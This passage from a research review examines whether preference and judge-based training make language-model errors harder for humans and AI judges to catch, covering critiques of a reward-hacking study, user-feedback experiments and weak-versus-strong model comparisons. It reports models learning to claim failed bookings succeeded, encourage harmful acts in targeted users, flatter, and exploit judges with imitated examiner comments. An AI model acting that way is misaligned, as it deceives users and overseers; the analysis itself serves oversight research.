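A further run kept the new model and instructions but again left out part of the passages. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which confirms that the model needed the full passages to learn the task. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text can't fully explain the original pattern. Either the newer model or the new instructions also made a difference, and Chandna and colleagues did not have the computing budget to find out which.

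Their definition of reward hacking requires the model's accuracy to fall. A model whose accuracy stayed at chance while its arguments grew more convincing would not meet that definition, but it would still produce the result that Wen and colleagues found in people.

The critique has two larger gaps. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups, although they point out that the task-specific reward model lacked the passage too. They also did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows how convincing the repaired model's remaining errors are. If evaluators' false positive rate had still risen from 46.7% to 70.2% while the model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, they would have accepted about 20 wrong answers in every 100 answers instead of 24. The repaired training could therefore have reduced the number of wrong answers evaluators accepted, even if they caught a much smaller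 share of the errors.

The programming task has milder faults. The code cut off the problem description in roughly 30% of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit may have encouraged dense code, which would help explain why the trained version's programs were hard to read, but they did not test this. They would be somewhat surprised if these faults accounted for most of the programming result.

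### A fault or part of the design?

Wen's team defended the experiment in a reply that accompanied the first version of the critique. They describe the flaws in the reward models as a deliberate part of a "model organism", a system that researchers build to study a problem under controlled conditions. They say the misleading behaviour was still unintended, because they never prompted the model to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. They argue that many ordinary rewards can be exploited, and that using one doesn't amount to eliciting misbehaviour on purpose.

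They also defend the set-up as realistic. Widely used training software cuts long texts short, and companies with less computing power than the leading developers may have to accept this. Leaving out the passage was meant to represent people who don't have time to check a long source, and earlier experiments on AI debate also kept the passage from the judges.

Chandna and colleagues answer that judges in those experiments had other help that the reward model lacked. Depending on the design, judges could hear both sides or question the debater, and a tool told them whether each quotation was genuine.

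The comparison with busy raters is partly reasonable, because three minutes is not long enough to read 5,000 tokens and raters of AI agents often see only a summary of what happened. But a busy rater can still look up a quotation, and people in the human evaluation could search the whole passage. The reply also gives little reason why the policy should have to answer questions about text it never received. A company might set up training that way by mistake, but it would want to fix the problem.

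The argument over intention is partly about how Wen and colleagues presented their work. They wrote that they were studying a standard RLHF pipeline and behaviour that emerges naturally from "standard, innocuous practices", in contrast to earlier experiments in which researchers had induced misleading behaviour on purpose. A table in their appendix does list the reward model's inputs without the passage, but it also leaves the passage out of the policy's inputs, so readers could not have learned from it that the policy received a shortened text. The critics are right that this should have been in the paper. Fluri also co-wrote *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), which argues more broadly that many studies of human-like misbehaviour in AI systems need stronger evidence before critical safety decisions rest on them.

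### What survives

The human measurements remain valid because faults in the training affect why the models produced those outputs, not how people responded to them. People who had the source text and an incentive to be right accepted more wrong outputs from the trained versions than from the untrained ones. The experiment is therefore still good evidence that a small model can become much harder to check without becoming any better at its task.

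The claim that ordinary RLHF produces such outputs is much weaker than it first appeared, especially for reading, because developers normally give a model the text it has to answer questions about. The programming result is stronger, but the model was rewarded for passing two easy tests, so the result shows what happens when training selects for passing a superficial check. It applies to preference training only to the extent that raters' checks are similarly superficial.

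The faults also make the reading experiment a fairly clear example of the situation described in the previous section, in which a model can't do the task and whoever scores it can't tell. Wen and colleagues found trouble there, as the selection argument predicts. When Chandna and colleagues made the task possible, the easiest way to earn a higher reward was to answer correctly. It isn't known how often current training resembles the first case. It probably doesn't for questions about a document that fits easily in a model's input, but it might for research problems at the limit of a model's ability.

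Repeating the experiment with human evaluators and corrected training would settle much of this, but nobody appears to have published such a study. Most later versions have used AI judges instead of people.

### Training on users' reactions

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in commercial products through feedback from users rather than paid annotators.

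Carroll had earlier helped to study that kind of feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama 3 on the equivalent of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one scenario, the user asks the chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking system returns an error that only the chatbot can see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot reported the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. This closely resembles Lang and colleagues' example of a failed software installation, except that the behavior was observed in a trained model rather than calculated.

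In another scenario, some simulated users rewarded the model for encouraging them to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. An evaluator who checked a random sample of conversations would also have found very little wrong.

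Williams and colleagues tried using an AI judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking scenario, this stopped the model from lying about bookings, but it learned the subtler tactic of talking users out of booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

Williams and colleagues simulated these users and chose scenarios in which they expected problems, so the experiment provides little evidence about how common such behaviour would be. It does help explain why users' ratings may be easier to exploit than annotators'. A model usually has no information about which annotator will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share. Users reveal a great deal about themselves in conversation, so a model can also exploit weaknesses specific to one user.

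Meta has tried something similar with real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict when a user of the Meta AI chatbot would give a message a heart. They combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested the resulting chatbots on at least a million prompts each:

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
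|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the most heavily optimised model learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly to a user who hadn't finished. Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart, so a 28% rise reflects the reactions of very few people. The helpfulness score came from another reward model, and Han and colleagues did not measure factual accuracy. They noted, however, that the reward model for hearts seemed poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. Training on such a reward would do little to make a model more accurate, and factual errors are harder to spot than repeated goodbyes.

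OpenAI had a more serious problem with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 the company finished releasing an update that made the model markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

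OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, the automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage, and it released the update based on the users' response.

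Shapira and colleagues note that sycophancy often increases after preference training, so the episode fits a wider pattern. But OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed. Nobody had asked the trial users to look for errors, so there is no error detection rate to compare with the one in Wen and colleagues' experiment. The failure was also obvious enough for OpenAI to recognise it within two days of the full release. Before then, a few experienced testers had noticed something that the users' ratings did not show, but the company gave more weight to the ratings.

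## Training models against AI judges

AI judges make these experiments much cheaper. Kirchner and colleagues needed 75 contractors to collect 15,983 verdicts for their main study of human evaluators. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used about as many verdicts from an AI judge in a single 250-step training run, and the study had dozens of runs.

Researchers also have more control over an AI judge than over a person. They can start every run with an identical judge, or swap in a weaker one and change nothing else. Kirchner and colleagues chose AI judges partly so they could vary the capability gap. Developers also have practical reasons to use AI judges. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, note that human evaluation becomes more expensive as models' reasoning gets longer, though an AI judge's scores are only a proxy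 for what developers want.

However, an AI judge may make different mistakes from a person. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 software directories used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54. An automatic optimiser also raised one pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by packing every explanation with keywords that the judge rewarded, which a human reader would probably have found odd.

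### More approval without more correct answers

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on GSM8K, a standard set of primary-school mathematics problems. Each model acted as both policy and judge. The policy wrote four answers to each training question, and the judge scored them without an answer key. Zhou then used direct preference optimisation to train the policy on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. After two rounds, Zhou compared the judge's verdicts with the correct answers, which had not been used in training.

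Zhou also suppressed the policy's reasoning, so it could give only a final answer and a short explanation. This kept its accuracy low on problems it could otherwise mostly solve. On the 1,319 test questions, the pass rate of the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

The answers had changed as well as the judge's standards. On a subset of 128 questions, the original judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers the policy gave before training and 89% of those it gave afterwards. The wrong answers that passed after training were shorter on average than those that passed before it, and were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic errors. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by three percentage points and the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed.

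Zhou then showed the 4-billion-parameter policy's answers to judges that had not taken part in its training. These figures come from the run with the smallest effect on the panel:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after | Youden's J before | Youden's J after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (used in training) | 65% | 91% | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59% | 83% | 0.36 | 0.10 |
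| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Panel of Qwen 4B, Gemma and Llama, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% | 0.31 | 0.09 |

Every judge, including the larger ones, became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The false positive rate rose by 20 to 26 percentage points for the Qwen judges, 15 for Gemma and 9 for Llama, so some of what the policy learned was probably specific to its own model family. When the panel was used as the training reward, it still ended up accepting 73% of the policy's wrong answers, up from 41%, and a larger judge that had played no part in the training also became easier to fool.

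The effect doesn't always occur. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma as both policy and judge, approval rose without any gain in accuracy in three of five runs.

### The gap and its ceiling

The gap is the judge's pass rate minus the policy's true accuracy. In the notation used earlier, the pass rate is $pa + (1-p)f$. Subtracting the accuracy, $p$, gives

$$\text{gap} = (1-p)f - p(1-a),$$

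or (1 − accuracy) × false positive rate − accuracy × false negative rate. This is the same as $E^+ - E^-$ in Lang and colleagues' analysis. Since $f$ can't exceed 1 and the second term can't be negative, the gap can't exceed $1-p$.

After training, the 8-billion-parameter model was right 33.1% of the time, but the judge accepted 95.1% of its answers, a gap of 62.0 percentage points. The judge accepted 93.0% of the wrong answers, so accepted wrong answers made up 62.2% of all answers (0.669 × 0.930 = 0.622). The gap is only 0.2 points smaller than that, which implies that the judge rejected almost no right answers. The gap was close to its maximum of 66.9 points, which it would have reached if the judge had accepted every answer.

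Zhou calls the ceiling falsifiable, but in this form the gap can't exceed it, because a judge can't wrongly approve more answers than are wrong. The gap could exceed a ceiling based on the policy's accuracy before training if training made the policy less accurate. How close the gap came to the ceiling is more informative, because that depends on these judges.

### Why normal reasoning made the gap smaller

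When Zhou let the 4-billion-parameter policy reason normally, the gap after training was only 0.086, compared with 0.735 when its reasoning was suppressed. If greater capability alone made a model more deceptive, the gap should have grown. But with normal reasoning, the policy was already right 84% of the time before training, which left room for a gap of at most 0.164.

Despite the small gap, the judge still missed many errors. Normal reasoning cut the gap by almost nine tenths, but it cut the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by only about two fifths, from 91% to 54%. The comparison is rough because the normal-reasoning result comes from a single run on a related set of problems.

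A more capable model can have a large gap again on harder problems. Zhou tested this with a 1.7-billion-parameter model that reasoned normally about recent programming problems and solved about 30% of them. Before any training, the model, acting as its own judge, accepted 45% of its wrong programs. Zhou then generated 16 programs for each problem and kept one that the judge accepted, if there was one. Compared with taking a single program at random, this raised the gap from 0.20 to 0.59, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. The effect therefore doesn't depend on suppressed reasoning, but the policy has to be wrong often enough for the judge's mistakes to matter.

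### Making the judge answer first

Zhou also tried to make the judge harder to fool. Telling it to solve each problem itself and reject anything doubtful did little, and it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, which it could see throughout, it accepted only 1.2%, or about one wrong answer on the 128 questions used. A version that solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer did equally well on the full test set and also accepted 97% of right answers.

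The false positive rate fell because a judge that reaches its answer independently and accepts only an exact match can approve a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. The rate therefore can't exceed the judge's own error rate, which was about 7%. Zhou concludes from the earlier false positive rate of 71.9% that seeing the policy's answer had influenced the judge's supposedly independent solution.

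Alternatively, the judge may never have properly solved the problem when told to. Zhou limited the ordinary judge's reply to 256 tokens, but a later version that solved problems independently could use 2,048. Some of the improvement may therefore come from extra computation rather than the order of the steps.

More importantly, the judge could solve 93% of these problems, while the policy, with its reasoning suppressed, solved about 20%. Making the judge answer first gave it something close to an answer key. On the programming problems, where Zhou again kept one of 16 attempts, the same method reduced the gap for an 8-billion-parameter judge from 0.38 to 0.23. But for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap rose from 0.59 to 0.64. The method is also hard to apply to an essay or a research plan, which has no single final answer to match.

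Using the independent solution as the training reward stopped the exploitation. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. But the policy's accuracy hardly changed, so training on a reward that is hard to exploit doesn't necessarily help the policy solve more problems.

### The judge's quality or its lead over the policy?

A judge might resist exploitation because it is good at judging, or because it is much more capable than the policy. Wang tried to separate these explanations by pairing several judges with the same policies. The policies were versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which initially solved 33% and 61% of held-out GSM8K problems. Four judges from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families were each paired with both policies, and four others with only one, making 12 pairs. The judges stayed fixed and gave yes-or-no verdicts without reasoning.

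Wang measured a judge's quality before training, as the chance that it would score a random right answer above a random wrong one. The judge's lead over the policy combined this with the policy's accuracy, both converted to log-odds:

$$\text{lead} = \ln\frac{q}{1-q} - \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $q$ is the judge's quality and $p$ is the policy's accuracy. A large lead should protect the judge if the capability gap is what matters.

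Wang measured how deeply training fooled a judge by dividing the rise in the judge's false positive rate by the largest possible rise. A depth of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the judge accepts every wrong answer. Better judges were less deeply fooled, with a rank correlation between quality and depth of −0.69 (95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation between the judge's lead and depth was only −0.30 (interval from −0.80 to 0.34) and could easily be due to chance.

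Wang had also chosen two comparisons in advance, in which the judge with the larger lead should have held out at least as long:

| Comparison | Policy | Judge | Judge's lead | Training steps to a depth of 0.5 | Later depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 2.40 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 1.49 | 90 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.76 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.99 | 37 | 0.65 |

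In both comparisons, the judge with the larger lead was fooled sooner, and to a greater degree by the end. In the first, it reached the halfway mark 3.5 times as fast as the other judge. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the size of the lead alone determines how quickly a judge is fooled.

These results don't establish that the judge's quality is what matters, though. With only two policies, the judge's lead is its quality on another scale minus one of two fixed numbers, so lead and quality are closely related. The 95% interval for the difference between their correlations with depth runs from −0.95 to 0.00, which is not enough to show that the correlations differ. Wang's measure of quality also left much unexplained. A small Qwen3 judge scored about the same on it as a Llama judge paired with the same policy, but the Qwen3 judge gave way sooner and more completely.

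Each pair also had only two to four runs, all on one kind of problem, and no judge had more than 8 billion parameters. Only the small Qwen3 judge had fewer parameters than its policy, and it solved almost as many problems as the policy did (58.5% against 61%). The experiment therefore provides little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker than the systems they judge, which is the case that worries people most.

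In Wang's results, training against the 1.5-billion-parameter judge reduced the smaller policy's accuracy from 33% to 9%, while the judge came to accept virtually all of the policy's answers. The gap between acceptance rate and accuracy was about 0.91, well above the ceiling of 0.67 implied by the policy's starting accuracy. Zhou's ceiling therefore works only if training leaves accuracy roughly unchanged.

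As a control, Wang trained the larger policy the same way but rewarded correct answers instead of using a judge's scores. Its accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, whereas none of the judges produced a clear gain. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even when rewarded for correctness, so the judge can't be the only reason it failed to improve.

### A stronger policy and a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a more realistic pairing in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The trained model, which reasoned normally, started slightly below the judge's own accuracy of about 67% and soon surpassed it.

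Training against the judge at first raised the policy's accuracy, which peaked at about 73%, compared with 77% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Accuracy then fell while the judge's approval kept rising. The policy had learned to add comments that imitated the judge or another participant, and these appeared in about 90% of its solutions less than a third of the way through training. It also declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

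This result makes it hard to attribute Zhou's finding to suppressed reasoning or very small models. It also shows that training against a judge can improve a policy before the policy starts exploiting the judge. Without an answer key, however, developers would have trouble telling when to stop training.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, and the policy exploited it sooner. This agrees with Wang's finding that better judges resist longer, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Weakening the judge while keeping the same policy lowers the judge's quality and its lead together. (The main purpose of the study was to test debate, in which a second player criticises each solution.)

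### From AI judges to people

The selection argument and the formula for the gap apply to any evaluator, human or AI. The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over from human evaluators to AI judges.

One reason is that people and AI judges may miss different errors. In one of Wang's examples, a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31, which an adult who checked the sum would notice. People would probably also notice a solution that kept including text written as if by its examiner. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that even a fairly weak policy can learn to get high ratings from stronger AI judges, possibly by exploiting weaknesses that people don't share. But most of the 220 accepted answers that Wang classified went wrong in setting up the problem, for example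 by leaving out a step, and a hurried person could miss that too.

Kenton and colleagues point out that their judge and policy had similar designs and training data, unlike a human evaluator and an AI system. This difference may matter, because Zhou's table shows that accepted errors increased less for judges from other model families. Two other families are too few to show how much smaller the increase would be for people.

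A fixed judge also never learns from experience, while a human rater who keeps seeing the same trick may become suspicious. But in ordinary RLHF, the policy trains against a reward model, which may stay fixed for thousands of steps. Experiments with AI judges resemble that part of RLHF quite closely, but they don't test whether an answer that exploits the reward model would also convince a person.

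The effect of a judge's mistakes also depends on what kind they are. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model mostly memorised it for that one question, and only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. The judges' broader tendencies carried over much more. After one judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, the model refused to name 98% of the such capitals it had previously known. Models trained with judges that rewarded long answers also gave longer answers to new questions. If human feedback works similarly, raters' isolated mistakes will do less damage than their blind spots.

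Kirchner and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether training against an AI judge also helps human evaluators. They trained a model to write two kinds of solution to primary-school mathematics problems: correct ones that a much smaller AI judge would accept, and wrong ones that would fool it. They retrained the judge between rounds to catch earlier tricks. Over the rounds, human contractors became faster and more accurate at checking the solutions meant to be correct. This suggests that solutions that are easier for a small AI judge to check can also be easier for people to check. The model was somewhat less accurate than one rewarded only for correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes avoiding that loss by having a second model rewrite finished solutions in a form that is easier to check.

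The evidence that deception transfers is weaker. In an earlier pilot, contractors became less accurate at judging deliberately misleading solutions as the model's training went on. But only ten people took part, and they saw the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue or practice could have affected the result. The model was also rewarded for being wrong, which ordinary preference training doesn't do.

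The pilot included a setup closer to ordinary training, in which the model was trained only to win the AI judge's approval. The contractors' accuracy did not change significantly over three rounds. This is mildly reassuring, but the judge kept learning between rounds, unlike the fixed judges in the other experiments. With only ten people, the pilot could also easily have failed to detect a moderate decline.

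## Comparisons of weaker and stronger models

In the experiments described so far, researchers trained a model to please an evaluator. Researchers have also compared how hard it is to catch errors made by existing weaker and stronger models. These models are closer to the systems people use, but they differ in size, data and training at once, so the comparisons can show that errors became harder to catch but not why.

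### From non-answers to wrong answers

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open-science project BLOOM. They included raw language models and models further trained to follow instructions, often with human feedback. The models were tested on addition with numbers of up to 100 digits, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as reformatting a list. A program classified about 4.2 million outputs as correct, incorrect or "avoidant".

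The instruction-trained models gave more correct answers than the raw ones, but they also gave more incorrect answers, because they avoided questions much less often. GPT-4 almost never avoided one. Much of the raw models' avoidance consisted of text that could not be read as an answer, rather than refusals. Still, the newer models were not much more likely to avoid hard questions, where avoidance would have been useful, than easy ones.

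This change makes an evaluator's job harder even if the wrong answers are no more convincing than before. Suppose she catches 60% of wrong answers and always recognises a non-answer. An old model fails 50 questions out of 100, with 30 non-answers and 20 wrong answers, so she misses 8 failures. A newer model fails only 30, but always with a wrong answer, so she misses 12. She still catches 60% of wrong answers, but the share of failures she misses has risen from 16% to 40%.

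Zhou and colleagues also ran a study in which people recruited online, mostly non-experts, labelled outputs as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. The participants reliably caught wrong answers only on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams, where checking is simple. On the other tasks, they didn't do so at any level of difficulty. They could tell which questions were hard, but this didn't make them suspicious enough of the answers.

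The article breaks these results down by task and difficulty, not by model, so it can't show whether people missed a larger share of GPT-4's errors than of GPT-3's. It found that models' wrong answers replaced non-answers and that people overlook many wrong answers. Together, these findings are a good reason to worry, but the study didn't measure whether evaluators became less accurate.

The models were already dated when the article came out. Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024) collected reactions from outside researchers. One doubted that many people use chatbots for anagrams or long additions. Another had tried the article's example questions on a preview of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and saw a significant improvement. A press release, Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence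 language models, increasingly unreliable*, said the problems persisted in o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As support, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues posted dozens of examples online, which they call anecdotal. Both sides could be right, since a model can improve a lot and still fail on dozens of examples.

### Measuring whether an explanation exposes an error

Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of model strength more directly. They define error verifiability as the degree to which a model's explanation lets a rater tell whether its answer is correct. A rater sees the question with the bare answer and gives a verdict, and then a rater sees the same answer with the explanation. Every answer falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it is correct and whether the verdict on the bare answer was:

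| | Bare answer misjudged | Bare answer judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is wrong** | The explanation has to expose an error that the rater would have missed (FP) | The explanation must not talk the rater out of rejecting it (TN) |
| **Answer is right** | The explanation has to win over a rater who would have rejected it (FN) | The explanation must not put the rater off (TP) |

The score for each cell is the share of verdicts that are correct once the rater has the explanation. The overall measure is the plain average of the four:

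$$v_{\text{bal}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(v_{\text{FP}} + v_{\text{TN}} + v_{\text{FN}} + v_{\text{TP}}\right).$$

A rater who guesses scores 0.5, as does one who accepts every answer. In the two cells for wrong answers, the score is the share of errors the rater catches. One cell covers errors that are hard to catch from the answer alone, and the other covers easy ones.

The raters were three small AI models: GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They could reason briefly about a bare answer, but had to reply yes or no at once when they also saw the explanation. Zhu and colleagues chose this arrangement because it matched human verdicts best in a small trial. However, when a rater rejects a bare answer and then accepts it with its explanation, the change may be due to either the explanation's persuasiveness or the rater's inability to reason before replying.

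### The most accurate models scored lowest

They rated seven models on 200 questions from each of five benchmarks. Two of these were mathematical (GSM8K and the harder MATH500), two covered academic subjects (MMLU and MMLU-Pro), and TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The more accurate models tended to have lower verifiability, and nearly all of the difference came from their wrong answers. These are the results for MMLU-Pro:

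| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers (approx.) | Caught, of those missed without the explanation | Caught, of those caught without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 29% | 143 | 58% | 92% |
| Tulu 3.1 8B | 38% | 123 | 51% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 119 | 38% | 71% |
| Qwen3 8B | 51% | 99 | 36% | 66% |
| Grok-4 | 69% | 61 | 17% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79% | 41 | 18% | 39% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80% | 40 | 30% | 44% |

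MMLU-Pro is a fairer test than the mathematics benchmarks, where the strongest models make very few errors. Qwen3 answered 98% of the MATH500 questions correctly, so its score of zero in one of the wrong-answer cells is based on at most about four answers. DeepSeek-V3's GSM8K figures are based on about eight wrong answers, split between two cells. On MMLU-Pro, every model made at least 40 errors, and the raters still caught far fewer of the stronger models' errors.

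The trend is less consistent across the five benchmarks than Zhu and colleagues claim. On MATH500, Llama 4 Maverick had the best overall score while answering 90% of the questions correctly. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3 had the best score and was more accurate than Llama 3.1, Tulu and OLMo.

Some of the answers counted as the stronger models' errors may also have been correct. The program that graded the multiple-choice questions marked an answer wrong if it couldn't find a letter in it, so a correct answer in an unexpected format would have counted as a mistake, and a rater who accepted it would have counted as fooled. This may explain Grok-4's suspiciously low accuracy of 72% on MMLU, which leading models had already exceeded in 2023. Mistakes in the answer key have the same effect, and they make up a larger share of a model's apparent errors as its real errors become rarer.

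Even with perfect grading, the comparison would mix the effect of model strength with that of question difficulty, because a stronger model's wrong answers come from harder questions. The table does show that small AI raters forced to decide quickly catch a much smaller share of stronger models' errors than of weaker models'.

### Before and after preference optimisation

Zhu and colleagues also followed Tulu and OLMo through training, from the raw model to the released one. They stress the change from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, to direct preference optimisation. On GSM8K, Tulu's score for wrong answers that raters had missed without the explanation fell from 0.717 to 0.602 at this step. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference optimisation made all the explanations more fluent and so removed cues that had revealed errors.

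That one figure is too noisy to support a strong conclusion. Their tables give three different scores in this cell for the final version of Tulu on the same benchmark (0.66, 0.51 and 0.42), and the spread is twice the size of the drop. Tulu's accuracy also rose from 66% to 82% at this step, so its wrong answers fell from about 68 to 36, and raters had misjudged only some of those without the explanation.

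The full set of results is more convincing. It covers two models on four benchmarks, which makes eight comparisons:

| Cell | Score fell after preference optimisation | Score rose |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, missed without explanation | 6 | 2 |
| Wrong answer, caught without explanation | 8 | 0 |
| Right answer, rejected without explanation | 0 | 8 |
| Right answer, accepted without explanation | 2 | 6 |

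Raters became more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, which fits the idea that preference optimisation makes explanations more convincing whether or not the answer is right. Their accuracy usually rose more on right answers than it fell on wrong ones, so overall verifiability went up in six of the eight comparisons. It fell only on GSM8K, the benchmark behind the headline figure. These results should concern anyone who relies on raters to catch errors, even though verdicts on an even mix of right and wrong answers mostly became more accurate.

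### Many models on the same problems

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a larger comparison that avoids some of these difficulties. The team, a different one from that behind the *Nature* article, had 15 models answer 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Each model then judged answers from all 15, reasoning before it gave a verdict. To compare error detection, the team used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once in 64 attempts, so the errors of strong and weak models came from the same problems.

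The error detection rate still fell steeply. In mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B and only 17% of those from Qwen3 32B. The same pattern appeared with nearly all the judges and in all three subjects, although this particular gap might partly reflect the judge's leniency towards a model from its own family. Judges also accepted slightly more of the right answers from stronger models, though they already accepted most of those from weaker ones.

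The kinds of mistakes in the wrong answers may explain this. Weak models often contradicted themselves or made other surface mistakes, which became less common as the models improved. A strong model was more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there, producing a coherent but wrong solution. This did not require training any model against these judges. If people respond in the same way, they could catch a smaller share of errors as models become more capable, even if training does not favor misleading answers.

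GPT-4o was better than the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B at judging answers from weak models, but its advantage shrank as the answers came from stronger ones. Checking helped most when the model producing the answers was mediocre. On one group of fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma 2 9B trailed Gemma 2 27B by 10.3 percentage points. After GPT-4o filtered out the answers it marked wrong, the gap fell to 2.5 points, largely because the smaller model's errors were easier to detect.

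*Hard2Verify* (2025) offers only weak evidence that checking is easier than solving. Three leading models wrote solutions to difficult open-ended mathematics problems, human annotators marked every step, and the models then judged their own steps. On nearly all the problems, each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. The paper presents this result as a hopeful sign, but a model that approved every step without reading it would have judged exactly as many steps correctly as it had written correctly. The result therefore shows only that each model's checking was better than blind approval, and a model could achieve that while still missing most of its errors.

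### Rewriting the explanations

If a polished explanation hides errors, a different explanation might reveal them. Zhu and colleagues kept the answers of three small models and rewrote only the explanations:

| Method | Change in $v_{\text{bal}}$, mathematics | Change in $v_{\text{bal}}$, factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Change of style (numbered steps, formal or simplified) | −0.080 to +0.030 | −0.014 to +0.043 |
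| Comparison with the model's other attempts | +0.024 to +0.083 | −0.069 to +0.036 |
| Notes from a stronger model's fact-check | not tested | +0.026 to +0.086 |

Tidying the style had no reliable effect, and on GSM8K it made every explanation less useful. The method that worked for mathematics was reflect-and-rephrase, in which a model compares the solution with several other attempts at the same problem and rewrites it to point out the doubtful steps. The gains were modest but appeared for all three models on both mathematics benchmarks, and came mainly from wrong answers. The method did not help consistently with facts. For factual claims, Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked each one separately, and a rewriting model inserted a visible note wherever that check had found a problem.

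Both successful methods give the rater information that the original explanation lacked. A note that a claim is false makes the error easier to catch, but the fact-checker then does much of the judging for the rater. Neither method was tested on the strongest models, whose errors the raters missed most. Comparing a model's attempts would probably help raters less if the model makes the same mistake every time.

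Making explanations sound less certain helped very little. The models' confidence predicted their errors so poorly that hedging every explanation worked about as well as hedging only the least confident ones. Picking one answer out of five by length, number of steps or the model's confidence brought no consistent gain either.

### Students and physicians

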